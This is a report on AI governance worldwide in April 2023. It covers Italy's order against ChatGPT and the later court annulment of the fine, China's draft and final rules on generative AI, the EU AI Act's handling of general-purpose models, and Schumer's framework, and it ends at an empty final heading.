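# AI governance worldwide in April 2023

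## AI and its rules at the start of April 2023

AI governance is the laws, official guidance and international agreements that public authorities use to influence how companies build and use artificial intelligence. It developed unusually fast in April 2023. Italy's data protection authority set conditions for the chatbot ChatGPT to return to the country, China's internet regulator published draft rules for similar services, and the majority leader of the US Senate announced a framework for legislation. Members of the European Parliament agreed on duties for the companies behind the largest AI models, Britain funded a taskforce, and the digital ministers of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, met in Takasaki, Japan. Only the Italian measure was immediately binding. The governments were mostly reacting to ChatGPT, though several were already working on AI policy when it was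 released.

### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter

The San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT online, free of charge, on 30 November 2022. A user types a question or an instruction in ordinary language and gets back prose, a summary or working computer code. OpenAI called it a "research release" and acknowledged that it sometimes carried out harmful instructions or showed bias, and that it usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant when it should have asked.

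ChatGPT spread very quickly. According to *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), from the Washington think tank ITIF, it had 57 million users by the end of December and probably 100 million monthly users by the end of January. TikTok had needed about nine months to reach 100 million, and Instagram two and a half years. The January figure is an estimate by the investment bank UBS, not a count by OpenAI. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) adds that UBS used data from the analytics firm Similarweb, which showed about 13 million visitors a day in January, more than double the December level. The record claimed in that headline is doubtful. *How popular is ChatGPT?*, from the research group AI Impacts, concluded that the mobile game Pokémon GO had grown faster, though it still counted ChatGPT as an outlier. The record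 hardly matters for regulators, because within a few months large numbers of people in many countries were typing personal questions into a foreign company's experimental service.

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model (the trained program behind a service such as ChatGPT), and gave paying ChatGPT users access the same day. The company did not disclose the model's size or training data. Microsoft had already built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, and Google opened access to its own chatbot, Bard, a week after GPT-4's release.

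During this race, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Aguirre (2024), in the institute's retrospective, *The Pause Letter*, dates it to 22 March. Wide press coverage followed a week later, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* reports that Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field, signed on 29 March. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

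The pause requested in the open letter was narrower than much of the commentary suggested. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that research in general could continue and that products already on the market could stay there. The same page set the threshold at models "larger than GPT-4", whereas the letter's wording was "more powerful". Size and power are different, and OpenAI had disclosed so little about GPT-4 that an outsider could hardly have checked whether a laboratory was keeping to either limit.

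No pause followed. Six months later, Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, despite more than 30,000 signatures, including Elon Musk's. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) nevertheless credited the letter with starting the worldwide conversation about AI risk, and listed a stricter EU draft, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House among the events since. This account comes from the letter's sponsor, and the order of events is weak evidence that the letter caused them. The European Parliament's committees had been working from a draft report since April 2022, and the Italian order rested on privacy law. The letter probably did more to increase the attention politicians could expect when they spoke about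 AI than to shape any particular rule.

### Generative AI, foundation models and general-purpose AI

Officials used three terms that spring, often for the same products. One was generative AI, which means AI systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code on request, such as ChatGPT.

The term "foundation model" comes from a Stanford University report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), and means a model trained on broad data at scale that can be adapted to many different tasks. One of the report's examples was GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Given a plain-language instruction, GPT-3 could do a passable job on many tasks for which nobody had explicitly trained it. The underlying methods, neural networks and self-supervised learning (training in which the data supply their own answers,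 as when a model predicts the next word), had existed for decades, but the Stanford researchers were surprised by the scale and by how much one model could then do. For lawmakers, this means that one company may train the model, another may build a product on it, and a third may use that product in a school or a bank.

General-purpose AI is the loosest of the three: AI that can serve many uses. The phrase was rare before the EU began work on its AI law, and drafters struggled to give it an edge. Under the definition that EU governments favoured in 2022, it was enough that a company intended its system to perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, translation or question answering. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, objected that this might take in something as simple as linear regression, the fitting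 of a straight line to data. They cited a survey in which 45% of European start-ups said that their products met the definition and another 13% could not tell. (Two of the three worked for the Future of Life Institute, which had its own views on what the law should catch.)

They proposed asking how many distinct tasks a system can handle, and compared four ways of finding out. A regulator could count tasks against an official list, but would have to keep the list current, and developers could design their products to stay just under the threshold. Testing how well a system performs would screen out a crude autocomplete program that can "write" a report only in theory. Adaptability, the ease with which a system picks up a new task from a few examples, suits language models well. The fourth was emergence, the appearance of unplanned abilities as a model grows, which nobody can reliably predict.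 The question was still open in April 2023, and the final law settled on a mixture. According to the definition reproduced in *General-purpose AI models*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a general-purpose AI model shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition also mentions self-supervision at scale, which is close to Stanford's wording for foundation models.

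In this report, a provider is the company or person that a rule holds responsible for an AI model or service, though each law differs on who counts as one.

### The European Union: one law in force, one in draft

ChatGPT was already subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed personal data since 2018 and is not specific to AI. The GDPR places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A controller needs a legal basis for every use, such as consent, a contract with the person concerned, or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh. National data protection authorities enforce the regulation and can fine a company or order it to stop processing data. A company with its main European office in one member state deals chiefly with that state's authority, while a company without any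 such office can face each authority separately.

The EU's AI Act was still a bill. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed it on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) summarizes the proposal, which sorted uses of AI by risk. The bill would ban a few uses outright, such as "social scoring" of citizens by governments. High-risk uses, such as scoring exams, assisting in surgery or weighing evidence for the police, would be lawful if the system met requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The great majority of other systems, including spam filters and video games, would remain free of these requirements.

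The whole scheme depended on a system's "intended purpose", the use that the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This works for exam-scoring software, but it works badly for a model whose maker has declared no particular purpose and which will score an exam, draft a love letter or summarise a police file, depending on what someone types. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace the problem to the Commission's white paper of February 2020, which set out the approach by sector and intended use. GPT-3 appeared four months later, well before the bill, but the Commission kept the approach. They call this path dependence, and compare the later repairs to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

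If the maker of such a model had no duties, the duties would fall on whoever put the model to a risky use. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, a 2022 briefing, warned that small firms might find compliance too burdensome or even impossible, since they would have to make someone else's system meet the high-risk requirements. It also cited the organisation ALLAI's point that the user would still carry full responsibility for any damage, even with technical help from the developer.

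The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, had already drafted a separate part on general-purpose AI when ChatGPT was released. The text that went to ministers, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), is dated 25 November, five days before the release. The ministers adopted their position on 6 December, according to the press release *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022). Boine and Rolnick write that European policymakers recognised the gap after ChatGPT came out and added provisions late in the process, but the dates do not support this for the Council.

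Under the Council's solution, the provider of a general-purpose system would have to meet high-risk requirements if the system might be used as a high-risk system or as a component of one. The test was therefore possible use rather than intended purpose. The requirements would apply only after the Commission had adopted further rules adapting them to such systems, which it had to do within 18 months of the law's entry into force. Providers would also have to give companies building on their systems the information those companies needed to comply. A provider would be exempt from these duties if its instructions excluded all high-risk uses, provided it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. That last condition would have been hard to meet for a chatbot open to the whole public.

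None of this bound OpenAI in April 2023. The Council's text was a negotiating position, talks could not begin until the Parliament had its own, and the law did not enter into force until 1 August 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*.

### China, Britain and the United States

China had gone furthest with binding rules for particular kinds of algorithm. Its provisions on recommendation algorithms, which decide which videos, articles or goods a person sees, took effect on 1 March 2022. They required companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations. Services able to sway public opinion also had to file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. A second set of provisions took effect on 10 January 2023 and covered "deep synthesis", the official name for synthetic media.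 Providers had to verify users' identities and label artificial content that might mislead the public. These rules applied to text and dialogue as well as faked faces and voices, so they already covered Chinese chatbots before the CAC drafted rules specifically for generative AI.

Britain had decided not to legislate for the time being. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper published on 29 March, set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest a decision. Existing regulators were to apply them within their own sectors. There would be no new AI regulator, and at first regulators would have no statutory duty to take the principles into account. Ministers expected to add that duty later if monitoring showed it was needed. They argued that early legislation would burden businesses and quickly become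 outdated.

The white paper differed in tone from the Commission but shared its starting point of regulating how AI is used rather than the technology itself. Its foreword gave the example of a chatbot, which poses very different risks when summarising an article than when giving medical advice. The risks do differ, but this distinction leaves open who is responsible for a model that does both.

The United States had federal guidance on AI but no federal statute placing general duties on the companies that build or sell it. The White House published its "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" on 4 October 2022 with a disclaimer that it was non-binding, as the National Law Review's *The White House Releases "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* (2022) pointed out. On 26 January 2023 the federal standards agency NIST (2023) released a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. MeriTalk's *NIST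 Unveils AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* notes that an act of Congress, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, had directed NIST to write the framework. Existing laws on consumer protection, discrimination and credit also applied to AI.

### Calendar of April 2023

On 30 March the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and the order was in force when April began.

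- 4 April (announcement): President Joe Biden told his science advisers that technology companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe before releasing them.
- 4 April (announcement): Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation into OpenAI.
- 5 April (announcement): India's technology ministry told parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI.
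- 10 April (announcement): OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Tokyo and said that the company was looking at opening an office in Japan.
- 11 April (draft): The CAC published draft measures on generative AI for public comment.
- 11 April (announcement): An agency of the US Commerce Department asked the public how to hold AI systems accountable.
- 11 April (binding order): The Garante listed the conditions for suspending its limitation order, with 30 April as the first deadline.
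- 13 April (announcement): Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announced a framework for AI legislation.
- 13 April (announcement): The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, set up a task force on ChatGPT.
- 24 April (announcement): The British government committed £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models.
- 25 April (declaration): Four US federal agencies jointly stated that existing laws apply to automated systems.
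- 27 April (draft): Political groups in the European Parliament reached a provisional deal on their version of the AI Act, including duties for foundation models.
- 28 April (announcement): OpenAI reopened ChatGPT to users in Italy.
- 30 April (declaration): The G7's digital ministers adopted a joint declaration in Takasaki.

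## Italy's order against ChatGPT and its suspension, 30 March to 28 April

The Italian case began on 20 March 2023, when a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of strangers' conversations instead of their own. OpenAI soon confirmed that the bug could also have exposed paying subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. The Garante learned of the bug from the press. Its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision with which it later fined the company, also records OpenAI's account that the fault lay in an open-source software library, that the company repaired it the same day, and that it wrote to everyone who might be affected, including 440 people in Italy.

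On 30 March the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, used an urgency procedure to adopt order no. 112, the limitation order. The leak prompted the order, but its grounds were four suspected breaches of the GDPR. The Garante suspected that OpenAI had not properly informed users, or the other people whose data it had collected, about what it did with the data, and that it had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models. It also suspected that OpenAI was processing inaccurate data, because ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people, and that the company did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13.

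The order restricted the processing of data about people in Italy and did not require OpenAI to close its website. But ChatGPT cannot answer a question without processing what the user types, so OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy, and the press called this a ban. On a literal reading, the block satisfied only part of the order, because data about Italians who had never used ChatGPT were still in the training material and a user in Paris could still ask ChatGPT about those people.

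Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, called the decision disproportionate. He argued that practically every online service raises privacy questions and that the block could hurt Italian business. The Garante replied that it had no intention of holding back AI or innovation, but that companies had to respect the rules on personal data. Salvini had a point about blocking the service, since the GDPR also lets an authority order a company to comply while its service keeps running, and the Garante used that power twelve days after the decision. But OpenAI offered to meet the Garante only on 3 April, when the limitation order was already in force.

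### The nine measures of order no. 114

The Garante's board and OpenAI's senior managers met by video on 5 April. In letters of 6 and 7 April, the company offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to revoke the limitation order. The board instead ratified the limitation order on 8 April, and on 11 April it adopted order no. 114, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which listed nine measures. OpenAI had until 30 April to carry out measures 1 to 7, and the Garante would suspend the limitation order from the day OpenAI had done so. The inquiry into past breaches would continue, and the Garante could intervene again, urgently if necessary, if it found the measures inadequate.

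OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 28 April that it had complied with measures 1 to 7, and reopened ChatGPT in Italy the same day.

| Measure | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice telling users and non-users how it processes their data for training and what rights they have | 30 April | Published a privacy policy and help pages covering training |
| 2. Offer users and non-users a tool to object to the use of their data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Put up an online form for people in Europe, plus an email address |
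| 3. Offer a tool to correct false personal data in ChatGPT's answers, or to erase the data if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Took requests by the same form or by email, and said it was still researching correction |
| 4. Show the notice before registration, and to existing users on their return | 30 April | Added links on the home, log-in and sign-up pages and a pop-up window for existing users |
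| 5. Drop contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| 6. If it chose legitimate interest, give users an easy way to object | 30 April | Offered an opt-out form |
| 7. Ask all users in Italy their age and turn away minors | 30 April | Turned away under-13s; let in those aged 13 to 17 who declared that a parent had consented |
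| 8. Submit a plan for real age verification | 31 May, to start by 30 September | Sent a list of options on 31 May and named a contractor on 29 September |
| 9. Run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Placed newspaper notices and an interview without agreeing them first |

OpenAI did not fully meet every condition. It had no working method of correction, and its age gate was looser than measure 7 required because it did not exclude everyone who gave an age under 18. The Garante nevertheless welcomed the changes and let the service return.

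Relations between OpenAI and the Garante were worse over the later deadlines. OpenAI bought space for the campaign in *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, gave an interview to a business supplement. On 18 May the Garante objected strongly that nobody had consulted it. When OpenAI also offered television and radio messages, the Garante replied that the plans fell below expectations and refused to let OpenAI use its logo. OpenAI first listed five possible methods of age verification, including Italy's public digital identity system, and the Garante told it to choose for itself. It chose Yoti, an outside firm that estimates age from a selfie or reads it from an identity document, and passes on only the result. OpenAI's figures put the selfie method's average error at 1.79 years, so it will misjudge many 17-year-olds.

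### Why contract was ruled out and erasure allowed

The Garante's order gave no reasons for measure 5, but they follow from the GDPR's rule on contracts. A company may rely on a contract only for processing that it needs to perform that contract. OpenAI has to process a question to answer it, but it can give the same answer without training its next model on the question. The legal basis also determines users' rights. Users have no right to object to processing based on a contract, but they can withdraw consent. They can also object to processing based on legitimate interest, which is why measure 6 applied only if OpenAI chose that basis.

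OpenAI later maintained that it had cited contract as its legal basis only for providing the service, never for training. The Garante found the passage in the company's letter of 6 April confused and took it as a sign that OpenAI had not thought the question through. The Garante also did not approve legitimate interest in advance. In its press release of 12 April, *ChatGPT* (2023), it kept the power to check whichever basis the company chose.

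Measure 5 covered only the data of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI told the Garante in November 2023 that more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The Garante required a notice and a right to object for people who appear in that material, but did not specify a legal basis for using their data.

Correction under measure 3 is difficult because a language model has no entry for each person that an engineer could edit. It generates answers from statistical patterns spread across its parameters, and a false statement in an answer may not appear in any training document. The GDPR requires companies to erase or correct inaccurate data, so the Garante could lawfully accept erasure as a fallback, but erasure poses much the same technical problem. OpenAI said in November 2023 that it corrected errors where it could,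 for example by further training. Where it could not, it said it kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers altogether, which is closer to suppression than to erasure.

Suppose a schoolteacher in Bologna has never used ChatGPT, but a colleague asks it about her and reads a false story that she once lost a job for stealing school funds. In March 2023 OpenAI's privacy policy existed only in English and covered only data collected from users, so she would have found nothing in it about her case. From 28 April she could read how the company used web data for training and object to that use on a form. She could also ask OpenAI to correct the story or, if it could not, to erase her data. She did not need an account for any of this.

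The teacher would probably get less than she asked for. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes how OpenAI answered a complainant in the Netherlands who had asked in June 2023 for a copy of all personal data used to train its models. OpenAI said that its training data are not indexed by person, so it can search for an exact identifier such as an email address but cannot find every passage about someone. It searched for the complainant's email address, found nothing, and promised to filter the person's verified details out of future training. The Commission closed the file in May 2025 after the complainant did not reply to its last enquiry. Searching for the teacher's email address would not help against an invented theft either, and filtering future training data would not change the model her colleague is using.

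### Other inquiries

OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU in April 2023, so each national authority could act on its own, creating a real risk of contradictory orders. The European Data Protection Board set up a task force on 13 April to coordinate them. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) reports that Spain's authority opened an investigation that spring and France's received at least five complaints. It also lists inquiries in Poland and several German states. Canada investigated under a different law after a complaint that OpenAI was using personal information without consent.

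The task force reported in May 2024, but offered only "preliminary views" because the national investigations were still under way. No other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026.

### The fine and the one-stop-shop rule

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard OpenAI's challenge, lists the five breaches the Garante had found. OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 leak to the Garante, and it could not prove that it had identified a legal basis for training before it started. Its privacy policy was deficient, it had no system for verifying age, and it had not carried out the campaign required by measure 9. The charge about training concerned whether OpenAI had settled on a legal basis in time, not whether legitimate interest can ever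 justify training on personal data.

OpenAI responded that it had reported the leak to the Irish authority on 23 March 2023, one day before it incorporated a subsidiary in Dublin, and had assumed that the authority would inform its counterparts in other EU countries. It also argued that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview, and that the GDPR had not applied to it before people in the EU started using it.

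On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision, without ruling on any of these issues, because the Garante had lost the authority to make it.

This followed from the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, under which the lead authority is the one in the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment. The lead authority takes the binding decisions, in cooperation with the other authorities concerned. Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings and more than eight months before the fine.

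The Garante had tried to accommodate this by splitting the case. It sent Ireland the material on breaches it considered ongoing and kept those that had ended before 15 February 2024. In its view, the rules that applied when a breach took place determined who could punish it.

The judge, Damiana Colla, disagreed. She relied on a 2019 European Data Protection Board opinion, which is not binding but carries authority as guidance. Under the opinion, if a company acquires its first EU establishment while a case is pending, the case passes to that country's authority, and only a final decision fixes competence permanently. The Garante pointed out that the opinion describes its subject as "mainly" continuing breaches. The judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". She added that a court would otherwise have to examine the substance of a breach, to see how long it lasted, before it knew whether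 the authority could act. She also noted that other European authorities had handed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI broke the GDPR when it launched ChatGPT. The judgment also does not affect the limitation order or order no. 114, which were issued when OpenAI had no lead authority.

*Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), by Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, argues that the judgment leaves a gap in enforcement. A lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment in the EU, and OpenAI had none when the conduct took place. The paper therefore doubts that Ireland can punish OpenAI, and if Ireland can't, no authority can. It applies the same reasoning to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating, and argues that DeepSeek could stop every pending case by having an establishment recognised shortly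 before the first fine. By contrast, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, presumes that the Irish authority will now deal with the alleged breaches. The judge seems to have assumed so too, since she held that the file should have gone to Dublin. The weak point of her judgment is that she did not explain how Ireland could acquire power over conduct that had already ended.

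### What remained of the Italian order

The Cross-Border Data Forum's commentary credits the limitation order with real changes to the product, even though the fine was overturned. The dates support this: OpenAI's privacy policy had nothing for non-users in mid-March 2023, and six weeks later they had a notice and a form, which OpenAI presented to the Garante as compliance with numbered measures. OpenAI would probably have produced some of the paperwork anyway, since it had drafted a data protection impact assessment in February. The commentary also overstates the speed when it counts age verification among the changes made "within weeks". In April 2023 users only declared their age, and Yoti's checks were introduced in the autumn, only in Italy. The Garante obtained better information and a way to opt out, but it did not make OpenAI retrain or withdraw a model, and the problem of false statements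 about people remained.

There is no public sign that the Garante has appealed. In June, PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) still described an appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, as possible. In late November, the case timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) still ended with the annulment, though such trackers can miss filings.

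Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has not announced a decision on the launch of ChatGPT. Its dealings with OpenAI have mostly been consultations about new products. Before the EU launch of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it reviewed the company's impact assessment, asked for a demonstration and obtained clearer information for users, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this kind of supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries, but it can still produce results. On 4 December 2026, the DPC announced that several companies, which it did not name, had dropped plans to train models on private messages and emails that their AI agents can read (*DPC statement on AI agents*, 2026).

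## China's draft rules and the first proposals in Washington, 11 to 25 April

On 11 April 2023, the day Italy's Garante set its nine conditions for OpenAI, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft measures on generative AI and invited comments until 10 May. The draft's 21 articles dealt with the technology itself, whereas Italy had applied a general privacy law to one company. Chinese companies were rushing to launch products at the time. Baidu had presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March, and Alibaba presented a rival the day the draft came out. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so the draft mattered mainly to domestic companies.

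### Duties in the CAC's draft

The scope of the draft depended on an ambiguous sentence in Article 2. *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) translates it as covering the research, development and use of generative AI products, as well as services to the public. The Chinese original can equally mean that the rules cover these activities only where their purpose is to serve the public. Only the first reading would have covered a university laboratory whose model had no outside users.

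Article 5 defined the provider as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to offer services such as chat or the generation of text, images or audio. The definition included companies that supply an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests to a model. The draft held providers responsible as the producer of whatever the product generated, much as a newspaper is responsible for the articles it prints, although a newspaper's editors read the articles first. If a travel agency built a chatbot on Alibaba's model, both companies might be responsible for the same output, and the draft did not divide the responsibility between them.

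Article 4 set two main standards for content. Output had to reflect the "Socialist Core Values", twelve official values, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law, that the Communist Party has promoted since 2012. Among other things, it could not contain incitement to separatism, sexual material or anything that might upset the social order. Output also had to be "true and accurate". These standards can conflict. An accurate account of the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 would meet the second standard, but Chinese censors have removed such accounts from the internet for decades. The draft had no rule for such conflicts, but no Chinese company would have doubted that the political standard came first.

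Article 6 required a company to submit a security assessment to the CAC before launch and to file its algorithm in the register that China already kept for recommendation algorithms. The assessment fell under provisions from 2018, which let the company carry it out itself or hire another firm. The draft left unclear whether a company could launch while the CAC was still examining the papers.

Article 7 made the provider responsible for the legality of all its training data. The data could not contain anything that infringed intellectual property, and using personal information required the person's consent or another ground in Chinese law. Legitimate interest, the basis OpenAI chose in Italy, is not one of those grounds, though companies may make reasonable use of information that people have made public. The provider also had to be able to "ensure" that the data were true, accurate, objective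 and diverse.

Article 9 required users to give their real identity. Article 11 barred providers from profiling users based on what they typed, or sharing that input with others, unless another law allowed it. Article 17 let regulators require providers to disclose the source, scale, type and quality of their training data, their rules for data labelers, and their basic algorithms. OpenAI had withheld most of this information about GPT-4 a month earlier.

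Under the draft, regulators were to penalize violations using China's existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where none of those laws applied, Article 20 let regulators issue warnings and order corrections. If a company refused to comply, or the violation was serious, they could suspend or end its service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, about $1,500 to $14,500 at the time. For a company the size of Baidu, the fine would have been trivial compared with a suspension.

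### A false answer under the draft

Suppose a company in Hangzhou completes both steps and launches a chatbot. A user then reports that the chatbot described a recent bridge collapse over the Qiantang River that never happened. Under Article 5, the company is responsible for the story as its producer, and under Article 4, the story is a breach as soon as the chatbot generates it. Article 13 requires the company to stop generating it. The company could first filter answers about the bridge, but Article 15 also requires it to prevent a repeat within three months, through further training or similar methods. Meanwhile, the user can complain directly to the CAC.

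No company could have complied with a literal reading of Article 4, because a language model generates likely words and nothing in the process guarantees that they are true. But the three-month deadline for preventing repeats makes sense only if the drafters expected false answers after launch, and Article 20 began with warnings and orders to correct. In practice, the company in Hangzhou would have had a duty to fix errors. Even that would have been demanding, because further training makes a false statement less likely but doesn't rule it out. The model might still repeat the claim about the collapsed bridge when someone asked about river traffic.

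The objection is stronger against Article 7, which allowed no time for repair. Large models at the time learned from hundreds of billions of words or more, far too many for anyone to check. A collection of verified facts would also make poor training data. Novels, old newspapers and arguments between strangers contain many false statements, but a model learns how people write from them, and Article 7 also required the data to be diverse. Perfectly accurate data would not have prevented the bridge story either, since a model can combine true sentences about bridges and true sentences about collapses into a false one. If every company breaks a rule, the regulator can choose which ones to punish, and companies had more reason to fear that discretion than the fine.

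### What the final text changed

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies published the final version of the rules, the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, on 13 July 2023, and it took effect on 15 August. It softened most of the clauses in the draft that companies could not have met.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
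|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public; research and internal use are exempt |
| Assessment and filing | All services to the public | Services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
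| Quality of training data | Providers must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Intellectual property | Training data may not contain infringing content | Providers may not infringe other people's rights |
| Illegal output | Prevent a repeat within three months | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the regulator; no fixed deadline |
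| Real names | Required | No separate clause, though the deep synthesis rules still require identity checks |
| Fines where no other law applies | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None; warnings, orders to correct and suspension remain |

The most important change was that providers no longer had to guarantee accurate output, only to take effective measures against errors. A chatbot in Hangzhou that gives the wrong year for a Song dynasty battle no longer puts its provider in breach if the provider has taken such measures. The bridge story is less certain, because the Interim Measures still prohibit "false and harmful information" and a false report of a disaster could cause panic. The Interim Measures also kept the duty to uphold the Socialist Core Values and the provider's responsibility as producer of the content.

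It is hard to tell how much of this resulted from the public comments. The CAC issued the draft alone, but the state planning agency and the ministries of science and industry, whose job is to develop the sector, also signed the final text. Its new articles on sharing computing power and building public training data look like the work of these agencies. Regulators gave up little by dropping the fine, because the Personal Information Protection Law already allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of a company's annual turnover.

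In February 2024, a technical standard, TC260-003, set numerical thresholds for some of the requirements that were still vague. Testers had to draw at least 1,000 questions from a question bank, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. A company could not use a data source if more than 5% of its content was illegal or harmful. These thresholds are a more workable way to deal with imperfect models than either version of the measures, though the list of risks behind the tests devotes far more space to political and illegal content than to ordinary factual mistakes.

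### The Chinese register and later rules

Filing is formally a record, but for a public chatbot it works much like a licence. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, once it had clearance. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing, according to the latest official count, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November. The total at the end of 2025 was 748, 446 of them new that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

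By October 2026, a second register, run by the regulator's local offices, listed a further 955 applications that call a model someone else has already filed. The travel agency with a chatbot built on Alibaba's model would register there and have to display the model's name and filing number. This is a practical answer to the overlap that Article 5 of the draft created, but it leaves open who is legally liable for a false statement.

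Later rules have added to the Interim Measures without replacing them. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's data. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) records that separate interim measures on human-like interaction, aimed at services such as AI companions, took effect in July 2026. It also reports that a CAC campaign against AI misuse has so far led to action against more than 14,000 products and the removal of over six million pieces of illegal information. The two registers together hold about 2,200 entries, so many products probably run outside them.

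解, 任 and 周 (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, judged in April in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that China's system for regulating AI had basically taken shape. The government is still adding to it. In July the CAC published a draft revision of its general rules for internet services, with a new section on AI. The draft would forbid companies to force AI services on users, according to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026). On 26 November the National Data Administration opened a consultation on draft data rules for AI. These would bar AI companies from infringing privacy, trade secrets or copyright, according to Sina's *国家数据局：人工智能企业不得侵害他人隐私、商业秘密、著作权等合法权益* (2026). China has no general AI law, although Merits & Tree report that the planning agency wants to speed up work on one.

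### Schumer's four guardrails

Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader of the US Senate, announced his AI framework on 13 April 2023, two days after the CAC's draft. He had been circulating the framework among experts for months. In the Senate Democrats' press release, *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*, he called the Chinese draft a "wake-up call" and argued that the United States should not let China write the rules for the technology.

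He mainly proposed that companies should let independent experts review and test AI before each public release or update, and give users access to the results. Four "guardrails", named Who, Where, How and Protect, depended on this disclosure. Press reports explained the first three as information about who had trained a system and for whom, where its data came from, and how it arrived at its answers. "Protect" meant aligning AI with American values. That phrase resembles the Chinese clause on Socialist Core Values, but the US constitution's protection of free speech would prevent Congress from enforcing anything like the CAC's list of forbidden content.

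Schumer's framework had no bill text and did not specify which systems needed testing, who counted as independent, or whether a company could release a model that had failed. The Chinese draft sent assessments to a regulator that could suspend the service, whereas Schumer relied on informed users. The "How" element of his framework was also difficult to satisfy, since nobody in 2023 could fully explain why a large language model gave one answer and not another. By the end of the month, members of the European Parliament had agreed on clauses for foundation models, while Schumer was still promising to refine his proposal.

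### The accountability consultation and the joint statement

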